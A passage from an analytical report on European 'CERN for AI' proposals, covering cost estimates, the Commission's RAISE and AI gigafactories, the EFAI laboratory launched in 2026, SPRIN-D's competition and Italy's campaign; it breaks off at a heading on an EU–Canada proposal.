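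Chips and their connections make up 59 per cent of the cost. Doubling the price of electricity would add less than €1 billion, and halving every salary would save €2.25 billion. But each €10,000 change in the price of a superchip changes the total by almost €2.9 billion.

These are 2024 prices, and the Centre kept the same total in its 2025 blueprint. The effect of 2026 prices on the total is uncertain. The laboratory would cost about €27 billion if superchips and their connections cost a quarter less, and about €36 billion if they cost a quarter more.

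The total cost depends more on the number of chips than on their price. Each superchip costs about €130,000 over the three years, including its connections, building space and electricity. Google had already ordered at least 400,000 of them when the Centre made its estimate, and matching that order would have raised the total to about €58 billion. A laboratory founded now would also have to compete with any chips companies have bought since.

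The estimate covers only the first three years, and the Centre expects AI chips to last about four. Replacing the chips and connections on that schedule, at the same prices, would cost €4.6 billion a year. Staff, electricity and other running costs would bring the annual total to roughly €6.8 billion, nearly five times CERN's annual budget. The Centre admits that its initial sum could not fund the laboratory indefinitely and asks for long-term commitments. The seven countries behind EFAI are starting with just over €1 billion, about 3 per cent of the Centre's estimate.

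Nobody can check Renda's total in the same way, because he gives only an order of magnitude.

### A target for computing capacity

By September 2026 Vestager had left the Commission and was asking governments for something bigger than an institute for scientists. She published a Transformative AI Strategy for Europe with the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, the German government adviser Monika Schnitzer, the Oxford computer scientist Marta Kwiatkowska and others. They want Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity by 2030, up from about 5 per cent, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year...* If world capacity doubled by then, Europe would need six times its current capacity to reach that share.

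The strategy also calls for an alliance of willing countries to use Europe's strengths in the supply chain, above all ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers depend on. Stanciuc leads with these demands rather than a joint laboratory, and it is unclear whether the group wants one. Governments could reach the 15 per cent by attracting private data centres, without employing any researchers.

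### How the designs reached policymakers

The think tanks tried to have their plans ready when the new Commission took office in late 2024. Renda discussed a draft of the idea at a round table in Brussels on 24 June, published his paper on 11 July, and warned that the opportunity would close by early 2025. A week after his paper appeared, von der Leyen promised her research council.

The Centre for Future Generations, then called the International Center for Future Generations, released its report seven weeks later. In its press release, it wrote that von der Leyen had proposed a "CERN for AI" that would develop large-scale models. She had promised a research council and had not mentioned models. This framing let the Centre present its design as the missing details of her plan. The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024) covered the report on 4 September and noted that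 details of von der Leyen's idea were scarce. In October, two of the report's authors made their case in The Parliament Magazine, whose readers include members of the European Parliament.

The Centre also talked to EU institutions, national governments, companies and civil society groups, and organised its blueprint around the seven questions they raised most often. The blueprint thanks 14 people for comments. Four were fellows of the Centre. The others included Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament. Bálint Pataki, who co-wrote the blueprint, had been Maydell's assistant. Google DeepMind and CEPS each had one employee on the list. Asking for comments improves a plan and means that some people have already read it by the time it is published, though being thanked does not prove that they support it.

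Anyone could respond to consultations, which made it harder to stand out. Gomez's *Towards a European Strategy for AI in science* reports that the Commission received 166 responses to its 2025 call for evidence on AI in science, including 73 position papers, and that almost 600 researchers answered a separate questionnaire. The four research organisations used the call to offer themselves as hosts. In its own response, the Centre for Future Generations made the practical suggestion that RAISE, which officials were already preparing, could become the research hub of its €30 billion CERN for AI.

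The funding for the designs is harder to trace. Acatech discloses that the EU funds SAPEA, the consortium of academies that collected the evidence for EDIRAS. The Centre for Future Generations calls itself independent, but its blueprint names no funder in the acknowledgements or in the description of the Centre at the end. In the opening note, Renda thanks two colleagues and the round table participants but mentions no sponsor.

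### Do the designs underrate the difficulty?

Renda complained that the proposals he compared all promised trustworthy AI but contained very little about the inventions needed to achieve it. The same objection applies to his own plan. In 2019 he had concluded that AI had no easily specified milestones. His 2024 objective has a deadline but no test of whether a system is trustworthy enough, and he lists eight questions about costs, benefits and risks without answering them. He presented the paper as a way to start the discussion, which is fair, but it was not detailed enough for an official to write a budget line.

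The Centre for Future Generations calls trustworthy AI an unsolved scientific problem. It argues that the laboratory should therefore try several approaches at once, and that it could rent out its computers if it failed to catch up. This is a good argument for funding research but a weaker one for spending €30 billion, since some of the research would need far fewer chips. The Centre also argues that a smaller laboratory would produce inferior models that hardly anyone would use. It presents a chart of investment against value to show this, but according to the caption, the numbers are only illustrative.

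The evidence for the ARPA model is also thin in Europe. The Centre cites Britain's ARIA and Germany's SPRIN-D as adaptations of it, and concedes in a footnote that it is too early to judge either by its results. The Centre calls its blueprint, the result of five months of research, a starting point and asks for other perspectives, but it also says Europe does not have years to spend on policy studies.

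Hiring may be the hardest part of the Centre's plan, which depends on 3,000 people, some of whom could earn millions at an American company. EuroHPC, which has the legal form the Centre recommends, had recruited only 21 additional people by the end of 2023, for a total of 36. It blamed a lack of administrative staff and a shortage of specialists. The Centre replies that EuroHPC chose restrictive hiring rules and that a new laboratory could set its own. Better rules would probably help with salaries and nationality requirements, but specialists would still be scarce.

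## What did the European Commission do with the idea after 2024?

In the sixteen months after July 2024, the European Commission compared three things to CERN: a research council it had not yet designed, a group of very large computing centres, and RAISE, a "virtual institute" that helps scientists use AI. None of them was the central laboratory CAIRNE wanted.

### One sentence about a research council

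In *Europe's Choice*, the political guidelines for her second term, von der Leyen (2024) promised to propose "a European AI Research Council where we can pool all of our resources", and compared this to the approach taken with CERN. The promise appears in the chapter on digital technology and productivity, not in the separate chapter on research. It follows promises to give start-ups time on supercomputers and to get more companies and public services to use AI, and comes just before a passage on data policy. She gave no budget, site or legal form, and did not say whether the council would do research itself or award grants like the existing European Research Council.

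Von der Leyen published the guidelines on the morning of 18 July 2024, hours before the European Parliament re-elected her by 401 votes to 284. According to Science|Business, she did not mention research in her speech to Parliament that day, so she was probably not relying on the council to win votes. Euractiv still ran a headline about a "nod" to the €100 billion CERN for AI, using the figure CAIRNE and euRobotics had given for their moonshot.

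### Paris and the gigafactories

Seven months later, on 11 February 2025, von der Leyen used the comparison for a different purpose when she launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and she announced another €50 billion. The total included a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

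President von der Leyen told the summit, "We want to replicate the success story of the CERN laboratory in Geneva" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). The gigafactories would be shared machines for training very large AI models, and she invited entrepreneurs, investors and industries to use them alongside researchers.

The comparison with CERN works for the shared machine but not for much else. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Research Professional News that CERN was meant to advance fundamental science through international collaboration, and that a CERN for AI should not become a race to train ever-bigger models "in the name of 'sovereignty'". Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, thought the EU should make better use of EuroHPC before building anything new. Max Reddel of the Centre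 for Future Generations called the money "very promising" but asked where the gigafactories would be and how they would be run.

The Commission did not invite bids for AI gigafactories until July 2026. It wants up to seven. Each will have at least 100,000 of the most advanced AI chips, which would make it about four times as powerful as the EU's current AI data centres, according to the Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies can apply, and a gigafactory can occupy one site or several, in one or more countries. EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) lists the intended users as start-ups, larger companies, universities and public authorities. They could train new models there, adapt existing ones to a particular task, or run finished ones.

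The EU and national governments would together pay up to €10 billion for the AI gigafactories, and the Commission hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion. It estimates that each site will cost at least €4 to €5 billion. In the tender, it asks for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" (quoted in Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*, 2026). *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) notes that only about €1 billion had been committed and that the chips would still come from America.

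Seven gigafactories would cost about as much as the laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations designed, and would have at least 700,000 chips, compared with 400,000 in the think tank's plan. But the chips would belong to up to seven consortia, which would divide them among many customers. The tender pays for machines and buildings, but not for anything like the 3,000 researchers in the think tank's plan.

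It is also uncertain whether companies will build the gigafactories. So many showed interest in 2025 that the EU increased the number of sites to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Yet by 22 October 2026 nobody had submitted a bid, and the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days, so the lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline proves little, but the extension suggests that bidders needed more time. Electricity can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China, which makes it harder to run such a site at a profit. The Commission had planned to choose the winners by early 2027 and have the first machines running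 by mid-2028.

### From the research council to RAISE

The promised research council became RAISE, which the Commission announced in April 2025 in its AI Continent Action Plan, a programme for AI infrastructure and adoption. The Commission then consulted the public on a strategy for AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI in science* cites the consultation's full title, which ends with "paving the way for a European AI research council". The Commission published the strategy in October 2025, and Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, described it as a step towards a CERN for AI.

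On 3 November 2025 Virkkunen and the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, launched RAISE as a pilot in Copenhagen. The European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) does not mention a research council. It describes four kinds of help for scientists:

- computing power, with €600 million from Horizon Europe to buy time on the gigafactories;
- data, by helping scientists find gaps and put together the datasets they need;
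- people, through doctoral programmes and networks of research groups;
- research grants, as part of a plan to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to over €3 billion.

RAISE's users are scientists in any field. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in DG Research and Innovation, gave as examples a biologist in Copenhagen, a climate scientist in Warsaw and a humanities scholar in Rome. A group that wants to train a model of how materials behave, for instance, could apply for a RAISE grant and for computing time, and its members would stay at their own universities.

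The pilot has €107 million, all from Horizon Europe. Science|Business (2025) listed a €30 million call for scientific AI models, €28 million for networks of excellence, €30 million for doctoral training, €32 million for laboratory automation and €3 million for a secretariat. These add up to €123 million, so some of the money probably comes from outside the pilot. Even €123 million is less than half a per cent of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted to spend on its laboratory.

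University associations at the launch mostly welcomed RAISE and asked for more money. But Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist who co-writes an annual report on the AI industry, said after three sessions on RAISE that he still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms". Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called it "a process rather than a structure". There was also concern that projects might not start until 2028 or 2029, because most of the grants depend on calls in 2026 and 2027. Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning specialist at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, said that Horizon Europe projects designed before ChatGPT were still running and had little freedom to change course. Zaharieva promised to make the rules more flexible.

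### RAISE at the end of 2026

RAISE has grown mainly by adding advice, information and donations. In June 2026, while RAISE was still in its pilot phase, the Commission invited leading scientists to apply by 4 September for a High-Level Academic Advisory Board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). RAISE's working groups discuss questions such as how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible, one of the subjects in its *Open Science & Trustworthy AI*.

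On 15 October 2026 RAISE opened the RAISE Hub, a website that EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes as "a single place" for researchers to look for data, computing power and experts. It is accompanied by a discussion forum and an observatory. The Commission also asked companies and foundations to pledge free or cheap resources, such as software licences, computing time and access to models. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first donors. Their help may be valuable to individual scientists, but advocates had wanted a public institution partly to free researchers from dependence on companies like Nvidia and Google, and the Commission will review the pledges only once a year.

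The bigger decision is the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. When the Commission launched the pilot, it said it wanted to develop RAISE further under that budget and secure its long-term future, but it named no sum. National governments must agree on the budget unanimously and the Parliament must consent, so the Commission cannot promise the money by itself. RAISE's funding is still undecided, and without a share of the new budget it will have little to offer beyond the projects already under way.

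The Commission also plans a "moonshot" on next-generation AI in the research programme that starts in 2028. Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's unit for AI in science, said this would look beyond large language models to systems based on physics and other sciences. He wanted to prepare to lead the next phase rather than "chase the train now". The Centre for Future Generations had made a similar bet in its design.

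### The Commission's case for many sites

In September 2025, Russo defended the distributed design to Science|Business' readers and a Brussels conference. She said the Commission had concluded, after talking to scientists, that it should connect and strengthen what Europe already had "instead of creating new infrastructures". The Commission's scientific advisers had also favoured a distributed design for their proposed institute, EDIRAS. Their chair, Nicole Grobert, argued that a distributed institute, unlike a centralised one, would include all parts of Europe and give them easy access.

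This is a good argument for RAISE's approach. The climate scientist in Warsaw needs data, training and machine time, and a campus in another country wouldn't get her any of these sooner. Jørgensen's observation that some fields lack data while others lack computing power or skilled people also supports a flexible scheme. RAISE is easier politically too, because nobody has to choose a host country.

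The Commission does not explain how to build a frontier model. The gigafactories could supply the chips, but they will sell or allocate computing time to whoever qualifies. RAISE is a network that depends on researchers employed elsewhere, so neither has a team whose job is to train such a model.

### The trilemma

The day after the Commission published its strategy for AI in science, Reddel's think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, complained that it was "trying to do too many things at once". The think tank's paper *The RAISE trilemma* sets out three things that RAISE could be.

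RAISE could help academics get computing power. The think tank thought the Commission's design might achieve this, but warned that the benefits could go abroad if Europe had too few AI companies to use the research. RAISE could instead turn discoveries into products, as Germany's innovation agency SPRIN-D tries to do. It would then need managers who can take risks and move money quickly, but the think tank expected it to follow rules that require at least 14 member states to agree on important decisions. A third option was a laboratory that builds trustworthy frontier models with its own staff, which would cost far more and would need funding before the 2028 budget.

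These aims do conflict. A scheme that has to satisfy 14 governments will find it hard to cancel a failing project in one of their countries, and money spread over hundreds of grants cannot also pay for one large training run. However, a few months earlier the think tank had itself advised the Commission to combine a central research hub with SPRIN-D-style programmes and scientific applications, though it had assumed a much larger and more independent institution. The trilemma is largely about money, since RAISE might do two or three of these things with €30 billion but has to choose with €107 million.

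Computing time illustrates this. The think tank calculated that the EU would control at most 17 per cent of the gigafactories' capacity, with national governments and businesses controlling the rest. The €600 million set aside for RAISE is 2 per cent of the €30 billion that the gigafactories are expected to cost. That sum could greatly help academics, but a frontier laboratory would need most of a gigafactory to itself.

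### CAIRNE's six attributes of CERN

Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE's board, answered the Commission by listing six attributes they believe made CERN successful. Neither RAISE nor the gigafactories have most of these attributes.

| Attribute of CERN | RAISE | Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| An international treaty | No; the Commission created it | No; an EU regulation and contracts |
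| Independence from companies, single countries and the Commission, with only public money | No; the Commission leads it and companies donate resources | No; industry leads and should pay about two-thirds |
| A scientific and a political delegate from each member country | No; an academic advisory board, with separate coordination among governments | No; each consortium runs its own site |
| Large, stable, long-term funding | Not yet; €107 million for the pilot | Not yet; about €1 billion committed by July 2026 |
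| One site | No | Partly; up to seven sites, with machines rather than researchers |
| Benefits for all members, as visiting scientists take their knowledge home | Partly; open to scientists everywhere, but with no common workplace | Partly; users from many countries, but at most seven consortia |

CAIRNE chose the attributes in the table, and they match the institution it wants. A list that began with sharing costs and giving scientists access to equipment they could not afford would be more favourable to the Commission, because it would put RAISE much closer to CERN. Several of CAIRNE's attributes also overlap, since CERN's independence and stable funding both follow from its treaty. CAIRNE does not show that all six are necessary. CERN has a single main site because of its accelerators, while the European Molecular Biology Laboratory also has a treaty and stable funding but works from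 several countries.

The lack of long-term funding is harder to excuse. Scientists will not move countries or change their research plans for a pilot that may shrink in 2028, however many sites it has. CERN's founders also began with a small provisional budget, but they used it to design a specific machine and write a convention. RAISE's early money goes mostly to research projects and training, which are useful but do not commit governments to anything larger.

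### Did the Commission take over the phrase?

Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words" by adopting a popular idea, changing its meaning and announcing that it had delivered. They have a point, because von der Leyen applied the CERN comparison to privately led data centres, which CAIRNE would exclude because it requires purely public funding. Other officials then applied the comparison to a set of grants. Anyone who had signed CAIRNE's petition and read only the headlines could have believed that the laboratory would be built.

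They also overstate their case. They quote von der Leyen as saying in Paris that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The published speech does not contain these words, but the Commission marked it "check against delivery", so she may have added them when speaking or used them elsewhere at the summit. The phrase had several meanings before she used it, and the scientific advisers had applied it to a distributed institute three months before her guidelines. She had promised to pool resources in a research council, a vague commitment that did not include a treaty or a campus.

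The Commission could not have provided the first of CAIRNE's attributes anyway, because governments sign treaties. Hoos and Irgens seem to accept this, since they end by asking "a coalition of EU member states and like-minded countries" to found the institution. That would take the decision away from the officials CAIRNE had spent years lobbying.

### "We do not need to be the ones"

In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen told the Parliament, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology". She argued that Europe could still get the greatest value from it by using AI in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving vehicles. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from her 2025 address, when she described a European AI as essential for future independence.

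This was less of a reversal than it seemed, because she had already said in Paris that adopting AI in the key sectors of the economy "should be Europe's focus", in the same speech in which she compared the gigafactories to CERN. In 2026 she dropped the CERN part of that position, or at least stopped stressing it. The European Commission's official summary, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists three plans for AI: a meeting with the main frontier companies about pacing their work, cooperation with other countries on testing models, and new projects for industrial AI. The list includes neither RAISE nor a CERN for AI, though it covers new initiatives and RAISE was almost a year old.

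The speech weakened the argument for a public developer of frontier models. If Europe can profit from models that others build, it needs computing power to run them and people who know how to use them, and RAISE and the gigafactories can help with both. But Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that Europe still needs "enough technical depth in models and hardware" to keep an advantage in applying AI. Engineers mostly acquire that depth by building models. Less than three months after the speech, the Commission joined seven governments in launching EFAI, a laboratory to build them, so the speech was evidently not the Commission's final position.

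### Who caused the adoption?

Von der Leyen could have adopted the idea because of CAIRNE's campaign, the scientific advisers, Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness, ChatGPT or the Commission's own officials. The order of events rules out some versions of these explanations.

Draghi's report came out in September 2024, two months after the guidelines promised a research council, so its publication cannot have prompted that promise. In the guidelines, von der Leyen calls the report "upcoming" and says she will draw on it. She had commissioned it and may have known what was in it, but nobody has shown that the sentence about CERN came from Draghi. The report more plausibly helped the later plans, including InvestAI, by making European competitiveness the Commission's main theme. In 2026 she still presented her economic programme as "the logic of the Draghi and Letta reports".

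ChatGPT made large AI models a political problem, and it is hard to imagine the gigafactories without it. Before 2022 the Commission was funding networks of research groups, and by 2025 it wanted sites with 100,000 chips each. But ChatGPT had been out for 20 months when von der Leyen made her promise, and its release does not explain why she chose a research council or compared it to CERN. The start of a new term, when a president needs promises, fits the timing better. In Kingdon's terms, this was a change in the politics stream, and the solution had been available since 2017.

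The comparison with CERN is the best evidence that the scientists' campaign influenced von der Leyen. CAIRNE had been repeating it for six years, in Brussels and in the press, and had briefed Vestager and members of the Parliament. Von der Leyen writes in her guidelines that she drew on discussions with the Parliament's "democratic forces", where the idea had supporters such as Jörgen Warborn. The comparison could have reached her in several ways, but no document or interview shows which. CERN is also so famous that a speechwriter could have thought of it independently.

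The scientific advisers have a strong claim to have shaped RAISE's content. They recommended a "European AI in Science Council" in April 2024, and von der Leyen promised a "European AI Research Council" that July. RAISE then followed their advice to support scientists in every field from many sites. But Commission officials had preferred a network since at least 2020. The advisers may have persuaded them to extend the idea from AI researchers to all scientists, or given them independent support for something they already wanted to do.

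That makes the officials good candidates for policy entrepreneurs. In an earlier case, Jakob Edler and Andrew James (2015) found that Commission officials had been central in promoting security research as a new theme for the EU's research programme and in building support for it. The form of the two AI schemes also supports this reading. DG Research and Innovation had wanted public money for AI in science, which RAISE provides, and DG CONNECT had wanted governments and companies to share the cost of infrastructure, as they are supposed to with the gigafactories. Each department got a scheme that suited it without the two settling their disagreement, and the name of CERN was vague enough to cover both schemes.

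But officials who carry out a president's promise in the way they find most convenient are doing their ordinary job. Calling them entrepreneurs would require evidence that they pushed for the promise before she made it. Rüland's interviews ended five months too early to cover this.

It is fairly clear from the public record that CAIRNE's campaign did not determine RAISE's design, since officials already favoured a network, the advisers endorsed one, and the Commission built one. The campaign's effect on von der Leyen's promise is less certain. It probably made "CERN" a familiar comparison for European AI, and without it she might have promised the same council under a less memorable comparison. Drafts of the July 2024 guidelines, or interviews with the people who wrote them, could show where the wording of her promise came from.

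## How have national governments taken up the idea?

France, Germany and the European Commission announced a joint AI laboratory in November 2025. European leaders launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026 as the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with five more countries among the founders. Meanwhile, scientists in Italy were persuading politicians from both government and opposition to support a CERN for AI, and a mathematician in Montreal was calling for an institution shared by the EU and Canada.

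### What EFAI's founders agreed

EFAI is to be a non-profit laboratory that practises open science, keeps talented researchers in Europe and leads to new companies. Its founders want it to take on research that is "too long-term for private venture capital alone" but too demanding for universities, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026).

Companies have committed €800 million over five years, which is most of the cash announced so far. These founding partners include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl, and AMD, an American chip designer that competes with Nvidia. AMD's presence is awkward for a project that its founders present as sovereign, though a second supplier would make the laboratory less dependent on Nvidia.

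At the same summit, eight European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, promised to speed up AI development with projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). The pledge covered the companies' own projects and did not make them partners in EFAI.

The participating countries plan to contribute 100 million GPU hours a year for five years. A GPU hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. The yearly contribution equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, a ninth of the number the Commission wants in the smallest gigafactory. Meta used about 31 million GPU hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so a year's contribution would cover roughly three such training runs on similar chips. Leading companies now train models at a far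 larger scale.

Over five years, the countries would provide 500 million GPU hours and the companies would provide €800 million. The public contribution would be larger if a GPU hour is worth more than €1.60. The companies' money comes to €160 million a year. At the €500,000 per employee that the Centre for Future Generations assumed for its own design, the entire sum would pay for 320 people, compared with the 3,000 the think tank wanted.

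### A consortium instead of a treaty

The founders plan to set up EFAI as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that the EU created in 2022 for digital projects shared by several countries. At least three member states must apply, and the Commission approves the consortium after consulting a committee of national representatives. The consortium can then hire staff, own equipment and sign contracts in its own name.

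The Commission has promised to speed up the approval, so the leaders launched EFAI before it legally existed. CERN's founders took a similar risk when they started digging outside Geneva before enough countries had ratified the convention. But the founders had already chosen their machines, and their governments had signed a treaty. EFAI's governments have announced that they are "planning" to provide computing time, which is a weaker commitment.

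An EDIC suits a small group of willing countries. The Centre for Future Generations had recommended a different form, a Joint Undertaking like EuroHPC, which it thought would make the laboratory both accountable and flexible. It made this recommendation after commissioning a legal comparison from The Good Lobby. However, the Council has to adopt a regulation to create a Joint Undertaking, so governments that did not want the laboratory could have delayed it or asked for something in return. The seven countries can set up an EDIC without a Council vote.

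The Commission will have less control over an EDIC than over RAISE, which it runs itself. It takes part in an EDIC's members' meetings but cannot vote, although it can veto decisions about work funded by central EU programmes. Member states have to name a host country for the registered office when they apply. Researchers do not all have to work there, so choosing an office would not by itself settle the old argument over a single site.

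EFAI meets some of CAIRNE's demands better than RAISE does, because governments are founding their own laboratory instead of funding projects elsewhere. CAIRNE also wanted a treaty and purely public money, but EFAI will need a Commission decision to exist legally and will rely on companies for much of its budget.

### "Beyond Large Language Models"

EFAI's planners chose four early research priorities, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*:

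- reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward;
- agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks by themselves;
- physical AI, which controls robots and other machines;
- world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change and what their own actions would do.

The Élysée describes this programme as going "beyond Large Language Models", the technology behind ChatGPT. EFAI's budget makes that a sensible choice. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, a response to the November announcement, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets could train frontier models. EFAI is due to open in 2027 with little more than €1 billion to cover several years. It cannot keep up with the largest companies at what they already do, but it might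 find a method that needs less computing power.

However, those companies are working on the same four subjects, and reinforcement learning and agents are already central to their products. The four priorities that MLex named do not include the neglected approaches that the Centre for Future Generations had recommended. EFAI would still have some advantages as a non-profit. It does not have to release a product every few months, and the think tank argued that this structure would let it try riskier ideas.

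Telecompaper describes the laboratory's purpose as work on frontier AI models. EFAI could become a public developer of such models or a research institute that publishes new methods, probably depending on how it uses its first GPU hours. One large training run could take up several months' allowance, while the same machines could instead run hundreds of smaller experiments.

### Thirteen months from announcement to launch

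The project was originally called the European Frontier AI initiative. The November 2025 announcement promised the "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world", with competitive salaries, scientific freedom, efficient computing and unique data. This goal is less ambitious than it sounds, because the organisations that spend most on frontier AI are companies. The Centre for Future Generations saw promising signs in the plan but thought important choices remained.

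Thirty leading researchers had backed the project by January 2026, according to an internal document described in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026). France, Germany and the Commission were still driving it and planned to launch it in late March.

The launch came eight months late. By then the group had grown to seven countries, and the founders had changed "Frontier" in the name to "Future", which kept the initials. In the meantime, von der Leyen had told the European Parliament that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology itself. The new name is easier to reconcile with that speech, but this may be a coincidence. It also suits a programme aimed beyond today's models.

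This sequence resembles the leaders' route that Princen and Rhinard describe. The leaders announced a laboratory first, and its partners, funding and legal form followed over the next year. It also fits Øvald's account of policy windows, because the announcement committed the governments to doing something, and they then had to bargain to turn that commitment into a project.

No published evidence links the decision to a particular campaign. Hoos and Irgens had asked a coalition of member states to found a laboratory, and a coalition did, but it rejected or ignored two of CAIRNE's main conditions. The Centre for Future Generations and EFAI have a similar interest in new kinds of AI, but EFAI has a different legal form and a small fraction of the budget the Centre recommended. The 30 researchers may have made the project more credible, but Bertuzzi reported their support two months after the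 announcement, so it is better evidence of how the plan survived than of how it began. The campaigns may have helped by keeping the idea of a European laboratory in circulation for eight years. To show more, someone would have to find out who first proposed the laboratory to the French and German governments.

### A competition and a virtual laboratory

Germany is also funding a quite different route to frontier AI. Its innovation agency, SPRIN-D, presented a competition called Next Frontier AI at a research conference in Copenhagen in December 2025. According to SPRIN-D's *Next Frontier AI launches at EurIPS in Copenhagen*, the agency coordinates a European coalition for the project and wants it to produce three new laboratories.

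SPRIN-D will fund up to ten teams in stages, with a maximum of €25 million each, and will drop some of them after every round. After two years, up to three will remain, and each will get help to raise as much as €1 billion. SPRIN-D's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* explains the method: "We bet on the race not on the horse." The competition would cost at most €250 million, so the public risks much less than it would by building three laboratories outright. But the winners will need investors, who may care more about products than about open science.

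ELLIS, the network that opposed CAIRNE's central hub, has gained from the Commission's distributed approach. In November 2026 the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), which grew partly out of cooperation within ELLIS, won the competition to run a virtual institute under RAISE. The University of Copenhagen leads ELAI. It has 33 partners and another 21 supporting institutions, and the partners include Oxford, Cambridge, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology and the French research organisations Inria and CNRS (Nauka w Polsce, *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie*, 2026).

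| | EFAI | Next Frontier AI | ELAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | Seven countries, the Commission and companies | SPRIN-D and a European coalition | Universities and research institutes, with Commission funding |
| Structure | A non-profit laboratory | Up to ten competing teams, then up to three laboratories | A virtual institute with 33 partners |
| Money | Over €1 billion at first | Up to €25 million per team; each winner then tries to raise up to €1 billion | €17 million over five years |
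| Timing | Due to open in the second quarter of 2027 | About two years of competition | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

ELAI includes eight of Europe's ten best AI research centres by one computer science ranking, but its grant is less than 2 per cent of EFAI's initial funding. Divided equally, the grant would give each partner about €100,000 a year, perhaps enough for one researcher. The partners already employ their own scientists, so even a small grant can help them work together on subjects such as the efficiency and safety of AI, but it will not let them train models that compete with a large company's.

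The people involved in these projects overlap. Piotr Sankowski, who directs Poland's IDEAS research institute, is on EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). His institute is also ELAI's only Polish partner and leads the ELLIS unit in Warsaw. One adviser does not commit ELLIS to supporting EFAI, but the connection makes it less likely that the old rivalry will repeat itself. ELLIS had feared that a central laboratory would absorb the money without attracting the talent. EFAI can avoid the first problem if its private funding is new money, and the second only by hiring people who would otherwise have left Europe.

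### A Nobel laureate's campaign in Italy

The Italian campaign started with scientists. On 9 October 2025, Giorgio Parisi, who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Pierluigi Contucci, a mathematical physicist at the University of Bologna, led a round table in Bologna that resulted in a manifesto calling for a CERN for AI.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun signed it. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. They have since disagreed publicly about the dangers of AI. Hinton and Bengio consider them potentially catastrophic, while LeCun thinks others exaggerate them. Their signatures therefore gave the campaign something like the "image of unity" that CERN's historians consider important. But famous signatories do not settle questions about sites and budgets, on which CAIRNE had failed to unite researchers.

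Anna Maria Bernini, the minister for universities and research in Italy's right-wing government, gave the project her full support at a meeting at the Accademia dei Lincei, the country's most prestigious scientific academy. In June 2026, Elly Schlein, leader of the Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, also backed it.

Parisi's reputation probably helped win support from both the minister and the opposition leader. He had been president of the Lincei, where the minister could endorse the plan as an Italian scientific cause, and the opposition leader could later support it without seeming to adopt a government policy. Louis de Broglie and Isidor Rabi, also Nobel laureates, had helped CERN in a similar way, but that project still needed an official, Pierre Auger, to produce plans that governments could sign.

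Support from both sides is especially useful for a laboratory, which takes longer to build than a government usually lasts. Italy has to hold a general election by the end of 2027, and Schlein's endorsement makes the idea more likely to survive a change of government, but it provides no money. Italy was one of the nine countries that had sent CAIRNE letters of support by October 2019, and those letters did not lead to a laboratory.

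Given the dates, the campaign could have influenced Italy's decision to become a founder of EFAI, but it is unlikely to have prompted the project itself. France, Germany and the Commission announced EFAI within weeks of the Bologna meeting, and governments usually prepare such announcements for longer than that. Bernini's support for a CERN for AI does not show that she or the manifesto brought Italy into EFAI.

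### A proposal for the EU and Canada

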